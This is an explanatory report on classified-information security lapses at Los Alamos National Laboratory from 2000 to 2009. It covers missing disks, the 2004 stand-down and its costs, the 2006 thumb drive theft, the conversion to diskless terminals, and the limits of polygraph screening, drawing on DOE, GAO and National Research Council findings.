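The two drives belonged to the Nuclear Emergency Search Team, whose specialists would try to disable a terrorist's nuclear bomb. Each was about the size of a deck of cards and held information that could help someone design a nuclear weapon. On May 7, 2000, as a wildfire forced the town of Los Alamos to evacuate, team members went to move their emergency equipment off the site. They found the drives missing from a vault in X Division, where Wen Ho Lee had worked.

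The fire closed the laboratory from May 8 to May 22. Employees then searched for the drives, but nobody told the laboratory's director they were missing until the end of the month, and DOE headquarters found out on June 1. On June 16 the drives turned up behind a photocopier, inside X Division's guarded area but outside the vault.

DOE required a report within eight hours of discovering that classified media were missing. Deputy Secretary T.J. Glauthier told the House Armed Services Committee that if one of the employees who discovered the loss had found their car stolen, they would have called the authorities immediately. The University of California put six managers on leave.

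Richardson asked former senator Howard Baker and former representative Lee Hamilton to review the incident. Baker and Hamilton (2000), in *Science and Security in the Service of the Nation*, could not establish whether someone had stolen the drives or mislaid them. They thought the drives might have been unaccounted for since January. They considered DOE's rules thorough but so numerous that they were confusing. The team also shared its vault with another program.

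Baker and Hamilton found that almost everyone thought security was somebody else's job. Some DOE officials thought the laboratory was responsible for the team's security, while the laboratory's managers thought DOE was, especially after Richardson appointed Habiger. The contract clearly made the university responsible, but the former chair of the university's advisory committee on the laboratories did not know this.

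Some employees defended the three-week delay. They argued that the drives didn't count as missing until May 30, when staff established that nobody had sent them to another laboratory for an exercise. Laboratory managers rejected this and said the eight-hour clock had started on May 7.

Baker and Hamilton were more worried about fear among lab employees. Lee had been in solitary confinement since December for mishandling files, and the FBI was now questioning his former colleagues about the drives. Some of them had taken out second mortgages to pay lawyers. One employee recalled that a few years earlier, DOE's Albuquerque office had encouraged people to report more violations, but after the numbers rose, "they started coming after us." Another suggested offering an amnesty with a reasonable administrative punishment to learn the truth about the drives. Baker and Hamilton wanted DOE to drop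 its "zero tolerance" policy, because people who might go to prison for a mistake would stop volunteering information about it.

This is a good argument about future reporting, but it is weaker as an explanation for the delay in May. To avoid interfering with the FBI, Baker and Hamilton did not interview the people who might have been involved. The employees they met in August had been through an investigation that began only after the delay. The fire had also closed the laboratory for two of the three weeks.

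### Two disks that never existed

In December 2003 Los Alamos lost track of ten classified disks. Officials thought staff might have destroyed them without logging it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *10 Missing Disks Prompt Los Alamos to Halt Some Work*. The Los Angeles Times' *Classified Disk Is Missing at Arms Lab* reported that an inventory the following May failed to find another item that was waiting to be destroyed. On July 7, 2004, employees reported two more disks missing.

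The laboratory's director, Pete Nanos, later explained the mistake at a hearing published in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *A Review of Security Initiatives at DOE Nuclear Facilities* (2005). A custodian of classified material had issued barcode labels for new disks and entered them in the inventory database before anyone had attached them to disks. The employee who received the labels did not realize that the laboratory was tracking them. Staff later destroyed the unused labels without telling the custodian, so the database listed two disks that had never existed.

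An inventory in April 2004 should have caught the error, but two employees signed a sheet confirming that the disks were there, although nobody had checked. As a result, the records in July showed that two secret disks had gone missing since April. Laboratory officials acknowledged that they might have solved the mystery quickly if not for the false inventory sheet, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Los Alamos Shutdown Costly*.

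Within about five weeks, investigators suspected that the disks had never existed, as *Classified Los Alamos Data May Not Be Missing* (Kestenbaum, 2004) reported on August 11. DOE published that conclusion in late January 2005, and the FBI agreed. By then the laboratory had been at least partly shut down for six months.

### The 2004 stand-down

The missing disks were one of several reasons Nanos ordered the stand-down. On July 14, 2004, a laser partially blinded an undergraduate who was not wearing eye protection. The laboratory had also recorded 98 safety, security and environmental incidents in the year to June 2004, compared with 81 in fiscal year 2002. Nanos told Congress that earlier security lapses had mostly been honest mistakes, but that he now saw people disregarding basic rules. On July 16 he suspended everything except critical work.

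Officials sorted the laboratory's 384 activities by risk and restarted the safest first. All 341 low-risk activities, such as office work and unclassified computing, had permission to resume by August 18, and the 25 medium-risk activities had it by mid-December. Some of the 18 most hazardous took longer. The stand-down officially ended on May 27, 2005, after 315 days, and employees kept coming to work throughout.

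Nobody knows what the stand-down cost. The laboratory estimated $121 million, and NNSA gave an upper limit of $370 million. GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005) explains that the two used different methods. The laboratory counted labor costs only for the share of a unit's work that was still suspended, while NNSA counted the whole unit's labor costs until all its work had resumed.

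| Stage | Daily cost, laboratory's method | Daily cost, NNSA's method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before any work resumed | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| After low-risk work resumed | $6,000 | $10,000 |
| After medium-risk work resumed too | $1,000 | $10,000 |

The laboratory also left out most of the administrative costs of supporting suspended work. Including them would have raised its estimate to about $155 million. The true cost was probably between that figure and NNSA's limit. Two weeks into the stand-down, NNSA had told the laboratory to track its costs, but the laboratory did not create separate accounts for them until January 2005. It said reconstructing the costs for the previous three months would take 16,000 hours of staff time and cost $1.6 million.

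Taxpayers paid almost all of the cost of the stand-down. NNSA's contract allowed stand-downs for serious safety and security problems, so NNSA reimbursed the university for all but a disputed $14.3 million. Most of the delayed weapons programs had caught up by the fall of 2005. Other customers lost more than the weapons programs did. NASA, for example, received fewer of the small plutonium heaters that keep spacecraft electronics warm.

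The laboratory found more than 3,400 safety and security problems during the stand-down and had to fix over 400 of them before restarting the affected work. It destroyed about 15,000 pieces of classified removable electronic media and moved the remaining 20,000 into 20 guarded libraries. Some 4,500 employees had previously had direct access to the media, which about 40 custodians now controlled.

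But the laboratory probably did not need to stop nearly all its work to control its disks. Before the stand-down, it had already reduced its CREM from more than 80,000 pieces to about 35,000. On July 23, 2004, DOE also halted work with the most closely tracked CREM at all its sites until they had completed inventories. Almost all the sites resumed that work within six weeks, and those other than Los Alamos reported total costs of $13.2 million. The case for the wider stand-down therefore depends mostly on safety.

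### The thumb drive in 2006

On October 17, 2006, Los Alamos County police searched the home of someone who had worked for a laboratory subcontractor, as part of a drug investigation. They found several hundred pages marked as classified and a USB thumb drive containing images of what appeared to be classified documents.

The worker had spent months scanning secret documents in a vault so that weapons designers could search them electronically. DOE's inspector general, Gregory Friedman, concluded in *Selected Controls over Classified Information at the Los Alamos National Laboratory* that the worker had apparently chosen to ignore security training and take the material, and that the laboratory had made this easy.

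In 1999, Richardson had ordered the laboratories to make it physically impossible to move classified data to unclassified devices. But none of the USB ports on the classified computers in the worker's vault had been sealed or switched off, and many of the laboratory's 2,700 other classified work areas had the same problem. DOE had never written Richardson's requirement into its department-wide computer security policy.

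Los Alamos had bought lockable racks for such computers after an earlier security problem, but officials decided that computers inside a vault did not need them. Laboratory officials told Friedman that locked racks could have prevented the copying. The worker also had access to a high-speed classified printer that the job did not require, and the room was too noisy for colleagues to hear it running.

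Supervision was weak too. The security officer for these computers also administered them, so in effect they checked their own work. One officer was away from the vault about half the time and could not have known who was using the unlocked racks. A more senior officer was responsible for a network covering 22 square miles and did not know about the scanning project.

Censors removed Friedman's findings on the worker's security clearance from the public version of his report. The worker held a DOE clearance, and Friedman recommended improving how officials investigate and evaluate people before granting one.

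In March and April 2006, computer specialists at the laboratory emailed each other about the danger of the open ports and copied NNSA's local office. One wrote that it "would be a simple matter to plug some recording device" into them. The local office had the equivalent of one and a half people reviewing the laboratory's computer systems, and these reviewers did not have time to visit the systems. DOE's independent inspectors normally examined the classified systems every two years but had not done so for about four, partly because of the 2004 stand-down and partly because DOE had suspended reviews while the laboratory changed contractors. The stand-down and the change of contractor were two of DOE's strongest responses to poor security, and both had delayed an inspection that might have found the open ports.

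### Too many disks and unreliable records

Los Alamos put a lot of effort into counting disks after 2004, and the vault where the worker did the scanning also held a CREM library. But an inventory can only show that a listed item is missing. The laboratory's database listed two disks in 2004 that did not exist, and in 2006 an employee with an open port could create classified media that no custodian had recorded.

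There were so many items that even honest people were likely to make errors. Before the stand-down, employees kept CREM in 733 rooms spread over 40 square miles, with no common system for tracking it. Many custodians did the job part-time, with little training or authority. Records of larger equipment were unreliable too. In August 2004, the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Internal Controls over Personal Computers at Los Alamos National Laboratory* listed computers that were missing from the property inventory.

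These problems extended beyond Los Alamos. In August 2004, NNSA announced that staff at its own Albuquerque offices could not reconcile their records of three electronic copies of a classified document (NNSA 2004). Removing most of the disks was more promising than counting them more carefully, and DOE had announced plans for disk-free workstations two months before the stand-down.

### Did punishment help?

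After the 2004 incident, Los Alamos dismissed three employees and suspended four others without pay, including a division head. NNSA cut the university's fee for the year from a possible $8.7 million to $2.9 million, the largest such cut it had imposed on a national laboratory. "We got walloped. Unfortunately, we deserve this," a university spokesman told the Associated Press (Hoffman (2005), in *Los Alamos missing disks never existed*). Senator Pete Domenici called the cut unreasonable and accused NNSA of giving in to political pressure.

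The case for punishing people who falsify records is strong, since the false inventory sheet helped turn a clerical error into a shutdown. Punishing people for losing or miscounting a disk is riskier, because managers rely on those people to report it. In January 2003 the DOE Office of Inspector General found that Los Alamos managers, in handling reports of lost and stolen property, had given employees reason to think they should not raise concerns. Nanos testified that employees felt each new set of rules made them more likely to break one by accident.

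Sandia's director took a different approach in June 2004, when an inventory showed that a floppy disk was missing. In Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia Labs searches for missing floppy disk* (2004), he said he was heartened that staff had reported the loss immediately.

Fear of punishment is a better explanation for some of the Los Alamos incidents than for others. It may have contributed to the silence in 2000. Nobody has shown whether the employees who signed the false sheet in 2004 were afraid or just careless. In 2006 the specialists warned about the open ports, but nobody with authority acted in time.

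### A new contractor

In 2003, before the stand-down, Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham decided to open the Los Alamos contract to other bidders for the first time, because of repeated management problems. On June 1, 2006, Los Alamos National Security took over the contract. It was owned by the engineering company Bechtel, two other firms and the University of California, which now shared control of the lab it had previously run alone.

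In July 2007 DOE proposed fining the university $3 million and the new company $300,000 over the thumb drive, according to GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008). The scanning project had run under both contractors, from September 2005 to August 2006. The new company had inherited a laboratory that had not adopted most of NNSA's computer security requirements, and said it lacked the money to fix this quickly.

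On paper, the new contract gave the contractor a much stronger financial reason to perform well. Bidders could ask for a maximum annual fee of between $53.4 million and $79.7 million, with 70 percent of it depending on performance. But the contractor could earn extra years on the contract with a score of 85 percent, while Sandia's contractor needed 90 percent. Security seems to have counted for little. POGO's *DOE*, an article by a watchdog group, says the company received its full $1.43 million security award for 2007–2008, although DOE knew of problems in its accounting for nuclear material. If that was the whole security award, it was less than 3 percent of the maximum fee, compared with the 5 percent that security had counted for in the university's evaluations in the 1990s.

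Laboratory officials told GAO that since June 2006 they had destroyed about 1.4 million old classified documents and closed 28 of their 142 vaults. They also cited a reduction in closely tracked electronic items from 87,000 to 4,472 as an improvement. But the university had already made most of that reduction by March 2005, when Nanos reported a total of about 20,000.

The new company probably helped by continuing this work, but there is little evidence that changing contractors was decisive. GAO counted 57 incidents at Los Alamos between October 2002 and June 2007 in which secrets leaked or might have leaked, 37 of them in the most serious category. The published summary does not separate out the incidents that happened under the new company, which was in charge for only 13 of those 57 months. Some of the remaining faults were DOE's own. In August 2008 its inspector general warned that weak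 computer security policies left the whole department at risk of thefts like the one in 2006, according to Government Executive's *Energy told to tighten cybersecurity policies* (2008).

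## How did the laboratories stop classified data from being copied to portable media?

Los Alamos eventually moved the disks holding classified data out of scientists' offices and into guarded rooms, leaving the scientists with a screen, a keyboard and a mouse. DOE called this diskless computing, although the data was still stored on disks. The Rudman panel had warned in June 1999 that an employee could copy weapons secrets onto a tape and walk out with it. NNSA set a deadline of September 30, 2008 for converting Los Alamos.

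### From desktop computers to terminals

An ordinary classified computer kept its files on a hard drive in the user's office and could usually write to other media too, so anyone who could open a secret file could probably also copy it. Livermore had 2,309 removable hard drives for 1,227 classified desktops and laptops, almost two each, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Internal Controls Over Classified Computers and Classified Removable Media* (2003).

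One solution was to remove the disk from each computer and have the computer load its software from a server. Douglas, who worked on the systems of X Division, Wen Ho Lee's old group, described how this worked there in *Classified Medialess Computing in the Applied Physics Division*. Staff had sealed some ports with epoxy, switched others off in software, and disabled Bluetooth and microphone sockets. Douglas still considered the diskless machines too risky because they were full computers on the classified network. Someone could start one from a CD, attach a disk to it, or link it to a second network. Technicians also had to go from office to office to deal with each new weakness.

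In 2008 X Division was replacing these computers with terminals, which do much less. A working session goes like this:

1. The user inserts a smart card and logs in at a terminal that has no disk and is set to accept only devices such as a keyboard and mouse.
2. The terminal opens an encrypted connection to a server in a guarded room.
3. The server runs the user's programs and stores the files. It sends back a picture of the screen, and the terminal sends keystrokes and mouse movements.
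4. When the user takes out the card, the session stays on the server. It can keep calculating overnight, and the user can return to it from another terminal.

Each terminal cost about $500, compared with $5,000 to $10,000 for a typical classified desktop, though the division also had to buy more than 100 servers. The whole project cost $2 million for a division of 400 people. Douglas wanted the servers in a vault, inside locked racks that nobody could open alone. A dishonest system administrator would then need an accomplice with a Q clearance.

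The weapons engineers at Los Alamos chose a different design, which Martinez described in *Medialess Computing*. Most users still had a complete computer with a hard disk, but the computer stayed in a vault and a fiber-optic cable carried the screen image to the user's office. By about 2010, a date estimated from the processors Martinez listed, the engineers had 900 of these units and a support team serving 1,566 classified users. All their classified desktops were diskless, and outside the vault only the computers that controlled machinery still had disks.

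People still sometimes had good reasons to write to a disk. Douglas mentioned sending data to collaborators elsewhere, reaching groups that were not on the classified network, and moving files between computers with different levels of classification. After the conversion, nobody was supposed to do this in an ordinary office, and all writeable media would stay in places with controlled access, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Diskless Conversion Project helping Lab manage information security risk* (2008). Network Computing's *Los Alamos Launches Monitoring System* reported that after the 2004 loss, the laboratory had also begun testing a web form that recorded each disk as one employee handed it to another.

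### A vault run like a bank

Terminals are useful only where the classified network reaches, and the one at Los Alamos, known as the red network, originally served one part of the laboratory. In fiscal year 2003 the laboratory began extending it across the rest of the site. By 2009 it had more than 3,900 computers and other devices and about 3,800 users, according to GAO's *Information Security* (2009).

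In the summer of 2007, a few months after planning began, the laboratory opened the Super Vault-Type Room in an existing computing center to store the remaining disks. In *The Los Alamos Super Vault Type Room*, Kent (2008) compared it to a bank with safe deposit boxes. Professional staff ran the room and served customers through a window, while the owners of the data kept final physical control of the data. The staff had Q clearances and were in a program that checks employees' reliability, and two people had to control the entrance. By May 2008 the room held about three quarters of the laboratory's most closely tracked media.

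Kent also compared the system to a glove box, the sealed cabinet in which technicians handle dangerous materials through built-in gloves. Users could create and edit secret files but could not take them out electronically. The main remaining danger was that someone would record what appeared on the screen. Douglas expected that a thief would eventually be able to take data no faster than a video camera could record it. Lee copied files equivalent to more than 400,000 pages, which would take over 110 hours to film at one page per second.

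The room was only a prototype, with terminal computing for about 150 people, roughly 4 percent of the number who used the classified network a year later. Kent acknowledged that it was too small for the whole laboratory, which had money in its 2008 budget for a larger room.

### Why counting disks was not enough

Livermore was fairly good at keeping track of its equipment. In 2003 inspectors found all 86 of its classified laptops and all of the 272 desktops and 200 removable drives they had selected to check. But they also found a drive missing from Livermore's tracking system because an employee had overlooked it. The inventory still listed six desktops that Livermore had permanently shipped elsewhere, one of them in July 1999.

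Livermore's emergency search team was supposed to have two people check its classified computers and media every month. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General found that one person had been checking eight of these items alone, less than once a month. The official responsible did not know about the rule. NNSA replied that the team had been diligent and had checked its equipment every week, but without a second person.

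Even a very low error rate causes trouble in an inventory of about 15,000 pieces of classified removable media, the number at Livermore. If staff made one mistake for every 10,000 items they checked, a full inventory would contain one or two mistakes on average, and any of them could make an item appear to be missing. Los Alamos had cut its closely tracked media to about 4,300 pieces by March 2008, so at the same error rate, fewer than half of its inventories would contain a mistake.

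According to Nextgov's *Taming the wild west*, NNSA's head, Linton Brooks, thought in 2004 that the laboratories would always need some removable media and wanted to reduce it to a manageable amount.

Los Alamos removed the functions that let classified computers create or copy the most closely tracked media. Even a perfect inventory could miss a theft, because someone could copy a disk and return the original before the next count. GAO distinguished administrative controls, such as rules for handling disks, from engineered controls, which prevent employees from doing the wrong thing. Removing the copying functions was an engineered control, since employees could not use them even if they forgot a rule or chose to break it.

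### Nine years from warning to deadline

| Date | Event | Years since the warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 1999 | The Rudman panel warns that employees can carry out secrets on a tape | 0 |
| August 2000 | Officials discuss converting the whole weapons complex within six months | 1.2 |
| May 2004 | Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham proposes converting within five years | 4.9 |
| Summer 2007 | Los Alamos opens its central vault | 8 |
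| September 2008 | NNSA's deadline for Los Alamos | 9.3 |

Diskless computing was already in use by 1999. According to Nextgov, US intelligence agencies had adopted it earlier that decade, after the scandal over Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow.

The plan that officials discussed at Livermore in August 2000 would have cost $10 million to $15 million. POGO, which released documents from the meeting, said NNSA canceled the plan. Peter Stockton, then an aide to Energy Secretary Richardson, wrote in a memo that year that NNSA officials had shelved it because they feared it would hurt morale. The officials had first proposed a lockbox, which was more convenient for users but less secure. Stockton later joined POGO, so the two accounts are not independent, and NNSA may have had other reasons.

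An unrealistic cost estimate would have been one good reason for NNSA to doubt the plan. Los Alamos alone later spent $48 million, in 2009 dollars, to extend its classified network. But according to POGO, the plan was supposed to cover some of the most sensitive weapons information first, so NNSA could have started there even if it doubted the rest.

Abraham (2004) revived the idea in *Security Police Officer Training Competition*, a speech to DOE's guards on May 7, 2004. He asked officials to improve diskless technology until weapons designers could use it. He said that in five years no insider would be able to carry classified data off a site on physical media. The remaining disks would stay in central locations, and two people would have to be present whenever anyone handled them.

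That July, when two disks appeared to be missing from Los Alamos, Abraham told his deputy to look into speeding up the plan, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Abraham Directs McSlarrow to Take Personal Charge of Security Inquiry* (2004). Outside experts disagreed on how long it should take. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists said "it's not a five-year job," while David Daoud, an analyst at the research company IDC, thought it might take ten. Stockton believed that many laboratory employees were counting on Abraham to leave office after the November election. Abraham did leave, but this time the reform continued under his successor.

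Progress was uneven for the next two years. By August 2004, some groups at Los Alamos were using only a screen, keyboard and mouse. Friedman found in 2006 that some other offices there had covered their computers' ports with tamper-evident tape and others had disabled them in software, but many ports were still open. The laboratory had never developed a standard method. After the theft that year, managers said they had secured virtually all the vulnerable USB ports and collected the flash drives.

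NNSA ordered Los Alamos to finish converting to diskless computing by the end of September 2008. In March 2008 the laboratory said it had beaten its target for the previous year and would meet the deadline, though it was still considering requests for exemptions. There seems to be no public confirmation that the whole laboratory finished on time.

Other evidence suggests that Los Alamos had finished at least most of the work by September 2008 or soon afterward. In 2008 Douglas wrote that DOE no longer allowed traditional classified desktops with disks, and the weapons engineers had converted all of theirs by about 2010. If Los Alamos finished in September 2008, the conversion came nine years and three months after the panel's warning, but about seven months earlier than Abraham had proposed.

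### What slowed the conversion down

The conversion project had no extra money at first. On September 27, 2006, twenty days before police found the stolen thumb drive, the directors of all three weapons laboratories warned NNSA that proposed cuts to computer security would create unacceptable risks. They said they would have to give up improvements to classified computing.

For fiscal year 2008, Los Alamos requested $27 million for computer security but received $18 million. NNSA's chief information officer said the agency had weighed the risks at each site and could not afford more. DOE's independent inspectors had concluded in 2007 that NNSA had no formal process for weighing those risks.

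The network itself was probably the largest practical obstacle, because nobody can use a terminal in a building without a connection. GAO broke down what Los Alamos spent on its classified network, in millions of 2009 dollars:

| Fiscal year | Extending the network | Core security | Supercomputing | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2001 | 0 | 3.2 | 15.0 | 19.7 |
| 2002 | 0 | 10.3 | 51.4 | 64.5 |
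| 2003 | 0 | 9.0 | 53.7 | 64.9 |
| 2004 | 0 | 5.1 | 23.5 | 30.2 |
| 2005 | 21.6 | 4.9 | 31.4 | 60.4 |
| 2006 | 13.5 | 3.5 | 48.4 | 68.3 |
| 2007 | 6.2 | 4.6 | 31.9 | 45.6 |
| 2008 | 6.7 | 4.5 | 66.3 | 80.3 |

The totals add up to about $433 million and also include two smaller projects. Los Alamos began extending the network in 2003 with money from its general infrastructure budget, so those first costs do not appear in the table. The work sped up in 2005, when Congress began providing $40 million over two years.

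Scientific software caused more delay. X Division used several operating systems, and its scientists needed detailed three-dimensional graphics. When Los Alamos tested the terminals, moving images broke up because the processor could not decode them fast enough. The division had to add separate graphics servers, and Sun Microsystems, which made the terminals, promised a model with a faster processor. In 2008 the division still had no finished solution for Macintosh users.

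Security testers at Los Alamos found a flaw in Sun's server software, which the company fixed within two weeks. They also found a way around the block on USB storage that a system administrator could easily use. Douglas expected to install a firewall about a year later to prevent this.

These problems suggest that NNSA had some technical reasons for caution in 2000, when terminals were probably less capable. But plenty of classified work, such as writing reports, does not need advanced graphics, so DOE could have converted the people doing that work first.

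The same people had other security work to do. After the 2006 theft, the Energy Secretary ordered Los Alamos to correct a long list of faults by December 2008 or face fines of up to $100,000 per violation per day. The order required the laboratory to reaccredit every classified computer system, which meant checking and approving each system's safeguards again. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Lab closing out Security Compliance Order* (2008) described employees who worked nights and weekends to meet the order while keeping the laboratory's computers running.

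The thefts and losses and NNSA's fixed deadline helped speed up the conversion. The laboratory also saved time by using projects already underway, including the network expansion and the central vault. X Division tried to make the new system attractive to its scientists, who no longer needed to keep a separate computer for each operating system.

### What an insider could still do

Once the data was on a shared network, its security depended more on how well the laboratory controlled access. From November 2008 to July 2009, GAO examined five of the most important systems on the classified network at Los Alamos. The laboratory had taken steps to isolate the network from outsiders, but GAO concluded that a knowledgeable insider could exploit its weaknesses.

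Some users had more access than their jobs required. Poor password management made it more likely that an insider could guess a colleague's password. The laboratory logged successful and failed logins but not some other events. GAO put the specific examples in a classified report, so outsiders cannot tell how serious each fault was.

Los Alamos also had no list of the classified documents on the network and did not mark the files with their level of classification, so it did not know how many it had there or what kinds. An unlisted file on a server is safer than an unlisted disk, because someone can carry a disk out in a pocket. But without a list, the laboratory would have more trouble noticing that someone had read files they didn't need, or working out afterward what a spy had seen.

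GAO put much of the blame on how Los Alamos managed security. Each division looked after its own computers, and the central security office could not force the divisions to follow its policies. The laboratory's own tests had found 104 weaknesses in the five systems, but it had not yet written plans to fix them. GAO's testers found others the laboratory had missed. System administrators, who had the most power to do damage, did not have to take specialized security training.

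NNSA's local office had two people overseeing computer security at the laboratory. Some NNSA officials wanted four, but the office's manager thought two were enough. NNSA generally agreed with GAO's findings. It said that officials already knew about many of the weaknesses and that the laboratory had fixed most of them, but GAO had not tested the fixes.

Protection of Los Alamos's classified network appears not to have kept up with the network's growing importance. Core security spending fell from $10.3 million in 2002 to $3.5 million in 2006, while the laboratory was moving more of its secrets onto the network. The true amounts were higher, because these figures leave out some management costs that Los Alamos could not separate from those of its unclassified network.

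Diskless terminals do not prevent printing. By POGO's count, the 2006 theft included 456 pages on paper. X Division had about one networked color printer for every two offices. In 2008, Kent listed watermarks and printers that check a user's identity as future improvements.

The conversion also did little to keep classified information off the much larger unclassified network, because removing disks from classified computers would not stop someone from typing a secret into an ordinary email. According to Nextgov (2004), POGO reported in July 2004 that Los Alamos employees had sent 17 emails containing classified information over an unsecured network.

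In 2008 Los Alamos's unclassified network had more than 25,000 devices and 13,000 users. GAO's *Information Security* (2008) found that users had to pass a strong identity check to enter the network, but once inside they could create a simple password that gave them another way to reach some sensitive information. Los Alamos had spent about $51.4 million protecting the network since fiscal year 2001, yet its latest risk assessment did not account for problems that its own testers had found.

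In May 2008, 688 foreign citizens had access to the unclassified network. Of these, 301 came from countries that DOE considered sensitive, such as China, India and Russia, and many of them could log in from outside the laboratory. Laboratory and NNSA officials were worried, and Los Alamos had begun to limit these users' access.

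## Did polygraphs and limits on foreign visitors catch or deter spies?

Locking computer ports can stop employees from copying files, but not from telling foreign scientists what the files contain, so DOE and Congress also used polygraph tests to identify untrustworthy employees and restricted visits from foreign scientists. There seems to be no public record of either measure catching a spy at the weapons laboratories. They may have deterred some people, but nobody has measured this.

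### Who had to take a polygraph test

DOE had long used polygraphs to investigate particular incidents. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*, DOE began using them in March 1999 to screen employees who were not under suspicion. PDD-61 had required DOE to consider such screening, and the dispute over it had helped delay the other reforms.

A polygraph records breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and sweating while an examiner asks yes-or-no questions. If the person reacts more strongly to questions about spying than to "control" questions, the examiner takes this as a sign of lying.

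The Department of Energy's *Polygraph Examination Regulation* (1999) limited polygraph tests to six topics: espionage, sabotage, terrorism, unauthorized disclosure of secrets, unauthorized contacts with foreigners, and deliberate damage to or misuse of government information or defense systems. Examiners could not ask about an employee's private life and had to go over all the questions beforehand. The department recorded each session, and a senior examiner watched by closed-circuit television. Employees could refuse the test but might then lose access to the secrets they needed for their jobs.

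The rule covered eight groups. They included staff in DOE's intelligence and security offices, people who worked with nuclear explosives or large amounts of bomb material, and people with access to certain information about weapons design. DOE did not intend to test everyone with a Q clearance. The number of people covered changed repeatedly:

| Date | Program or proposal | People covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
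| March 1999 | DOE's first screening program | About 800 |
| August 1999 | DOE's proposed rule | 3,000 |
| Fall 1999 | Congress's first expansion | 13,000 |
| December 1999 | Richardson's plan | 800 |
| 2003 | Everyone the existing rules could cover | More than 20,000 |
| September 2003 | Deputy Secretary Kyle McSlarrow's proposal | About 4,500 |
| October 2006 | DOE's final rule | 2,000 to 2,500 in 2006–2007 |

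At first DOE tested far fewer people than these figures suggest. In December 1999, Richardson said that testing 800 people would be enough and that he would ask Congress to change the law. Instead, Congress widened the program again in 2000, adding everyone with access to a category of closely held intelligence.

When the Department of Energy (DOE) asked for public comments on its proposed polygraph rule, many people replied that polygraph screening had no scientific basis. But Congress made the program mandatory before DOE had finished the rule, and DOE concluded that it could no longer legally drop the program over doubts about the test's reliability.

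### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

In November 2000 DOE commissioned a scientific review of polygraphs. The resulting National Research Council report, *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), estimated their accuracy from 57 studies. All 57 tested people about a specific incident, typically a mock crime, and only four resembled employee screening. In these studies, polygraphs did much better than chance but made many mistakes.

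The National Research Council measured polygraph accuracy with an index that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect test. The index is the probability that the test will rate a randomly chosen liar as more deceptive than a randomly chosen truthful person. The median in laboratory studies was 0.86.

It expected polygraphs to be less accurate in practice, especially for screening. An investigator can ask whether someone took a particular file home yesterday, and both people will know what a truthful answer is. A screener has to ask a vaguer question, such as whether the employee has ever revealed classified information to an unauthorized person. Two employees who committed the same minor infraction may understand and react to that question differently.

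The Council then worked through an example with 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and a generous assumed index of 0.90. Examiners have to decide how strong a reaction counts as failing. If they count weaker reactions, more spies fail, but so do more innocent people.

| Result | Strict setting | Lenient setting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Innocent employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
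| Innocent employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Total who fail | 1,606 | 41 |

On the strict setting, 80 percent of the spies and 16 percent of the innocent employees fail. Because the imaginary workforce has 999 innocent employees for every spy, about 200 innocent people fail for every spy who does.

The lenient setting gives the right answer for more than 99.5 percent of employees, but it misses eight of the ten spies. Passing the test on this setting also barely lowers the chance that a randomly chosen employee is a spy, from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,245.

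The odds that someone who failed the test is a spy equal the odds before the test multiplied by the share of spies who fail, divided by the share of innocent people who fail. The odds before the test are 1 to 999. On the strict setting, the multiplier is 80 percent divided by 16 percent, or 5, so the odds become 5 to 999, or about 1 to 200. On the lenient setting, the multiplier is about 51, so the odds become roughly 1 to 20.

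A more accurate polygraph would not solve this problem unless it were almost perfect. The American Polygraph Association, which represents examiners, cites research that puts accuracy between 80 and 98 percent. Even if the test were right 98 percent of the time for spies and innocent people alike, about 200 innocent employees would fail along with the ten spies.

By the same arithmetic, polygraphs are more useful after a specific incident. If investigators have narrowed the suspects in a leak to ten people, one of whom is guilty, a person who fails the test on the strict setting has a better than one in three chance of being the culprit.

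DOE's program resembled the lenient column. DOE reported that very few employees failed, and the National Research Council concluded that a program with so few failures would miss most spies. DOE could have used a stricter setting, but someone would have had to investigate everyone who failed, and the FBI's Albuquerque office had struggled to keep even one agent on the Wen Ho Lee case. Doctors can follow an imperfect screening test with a more accurate one, but no such test existed for spying.

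A trained spy might also use countermeasures, meaning physical or mental tricks that change the body's responses. DOE acknowledged that foreign agents had beaten polygraphs this way, but thought doing so was much harder in real life than in a laboratory. The Council asked federal agencies for classified research on countermeasures, and they provided none.

The Council cited evidence that truthful people may react like liars on a polygraph, and so be more likely to fail, if they belong to a stigmatized group or if others believe they are guilty. This would have been a serious problem for Chinese American scientists at Los Alamos after the Lee case.

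The Council concluded that polygraphs were too inaccurate to rely on for screening federal employees. Its committee's chair, Stephen Fienberg, said in the National Academies' *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* that "national security is too important to be left to such a blunt instrument."

### Deterrence and admissions

DOE also argued that the tests would deter people from giving away secrets. An employee tempted to sell a secret might decide against it if they expected to take a polygraph within five years. Others might admit to lapses during the interview. Neither effect requires the machine to detect lies, as long as employees believe it can.

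The Council thought polygraphs probably had some value of this kind. There were many anecdotes about people confessing during polygraph sessions, but no direct scientific evidence of how useful the sessions were. There was also no evidence that people confess more readily to a real polygraph than to an inert machine they believe is real. Some intelligence agencies seemed to value the polygraph mainly for these confessions. In 1983 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found that security officials at the National Security Agency were more interested in what people admitted than in how they scored.

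In 2000 the Redmond Panel, which reviewed counterintelligence at the weapons laboratories for the House Intelligence Committee, called the polygraph an essential part of a broader program. But it found that many scientists doubted the test was useful. Their doubt is a problem for deterrence, because physicists who have read the research are less likely than most people to believe the test would catch them. The Council warned that evidence against the polygraph's accuracy would eventually make it less useful.

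I think it's plausible that polygraphs deter some people, particularly employees who are tempted or careless. The case is weaker for professional spies, who would have the most reason to learn countermeasures and could also find out how few people failed.

Any benefit of polygraphs has to be weighed against the danger of trusting a pass too much. Wen Ho Lee's examiners reported in December 1998 that he had passed. He may have answered truthfully about espionage, since nobody has shown that he was a spy, but the test did not uncover his copying.

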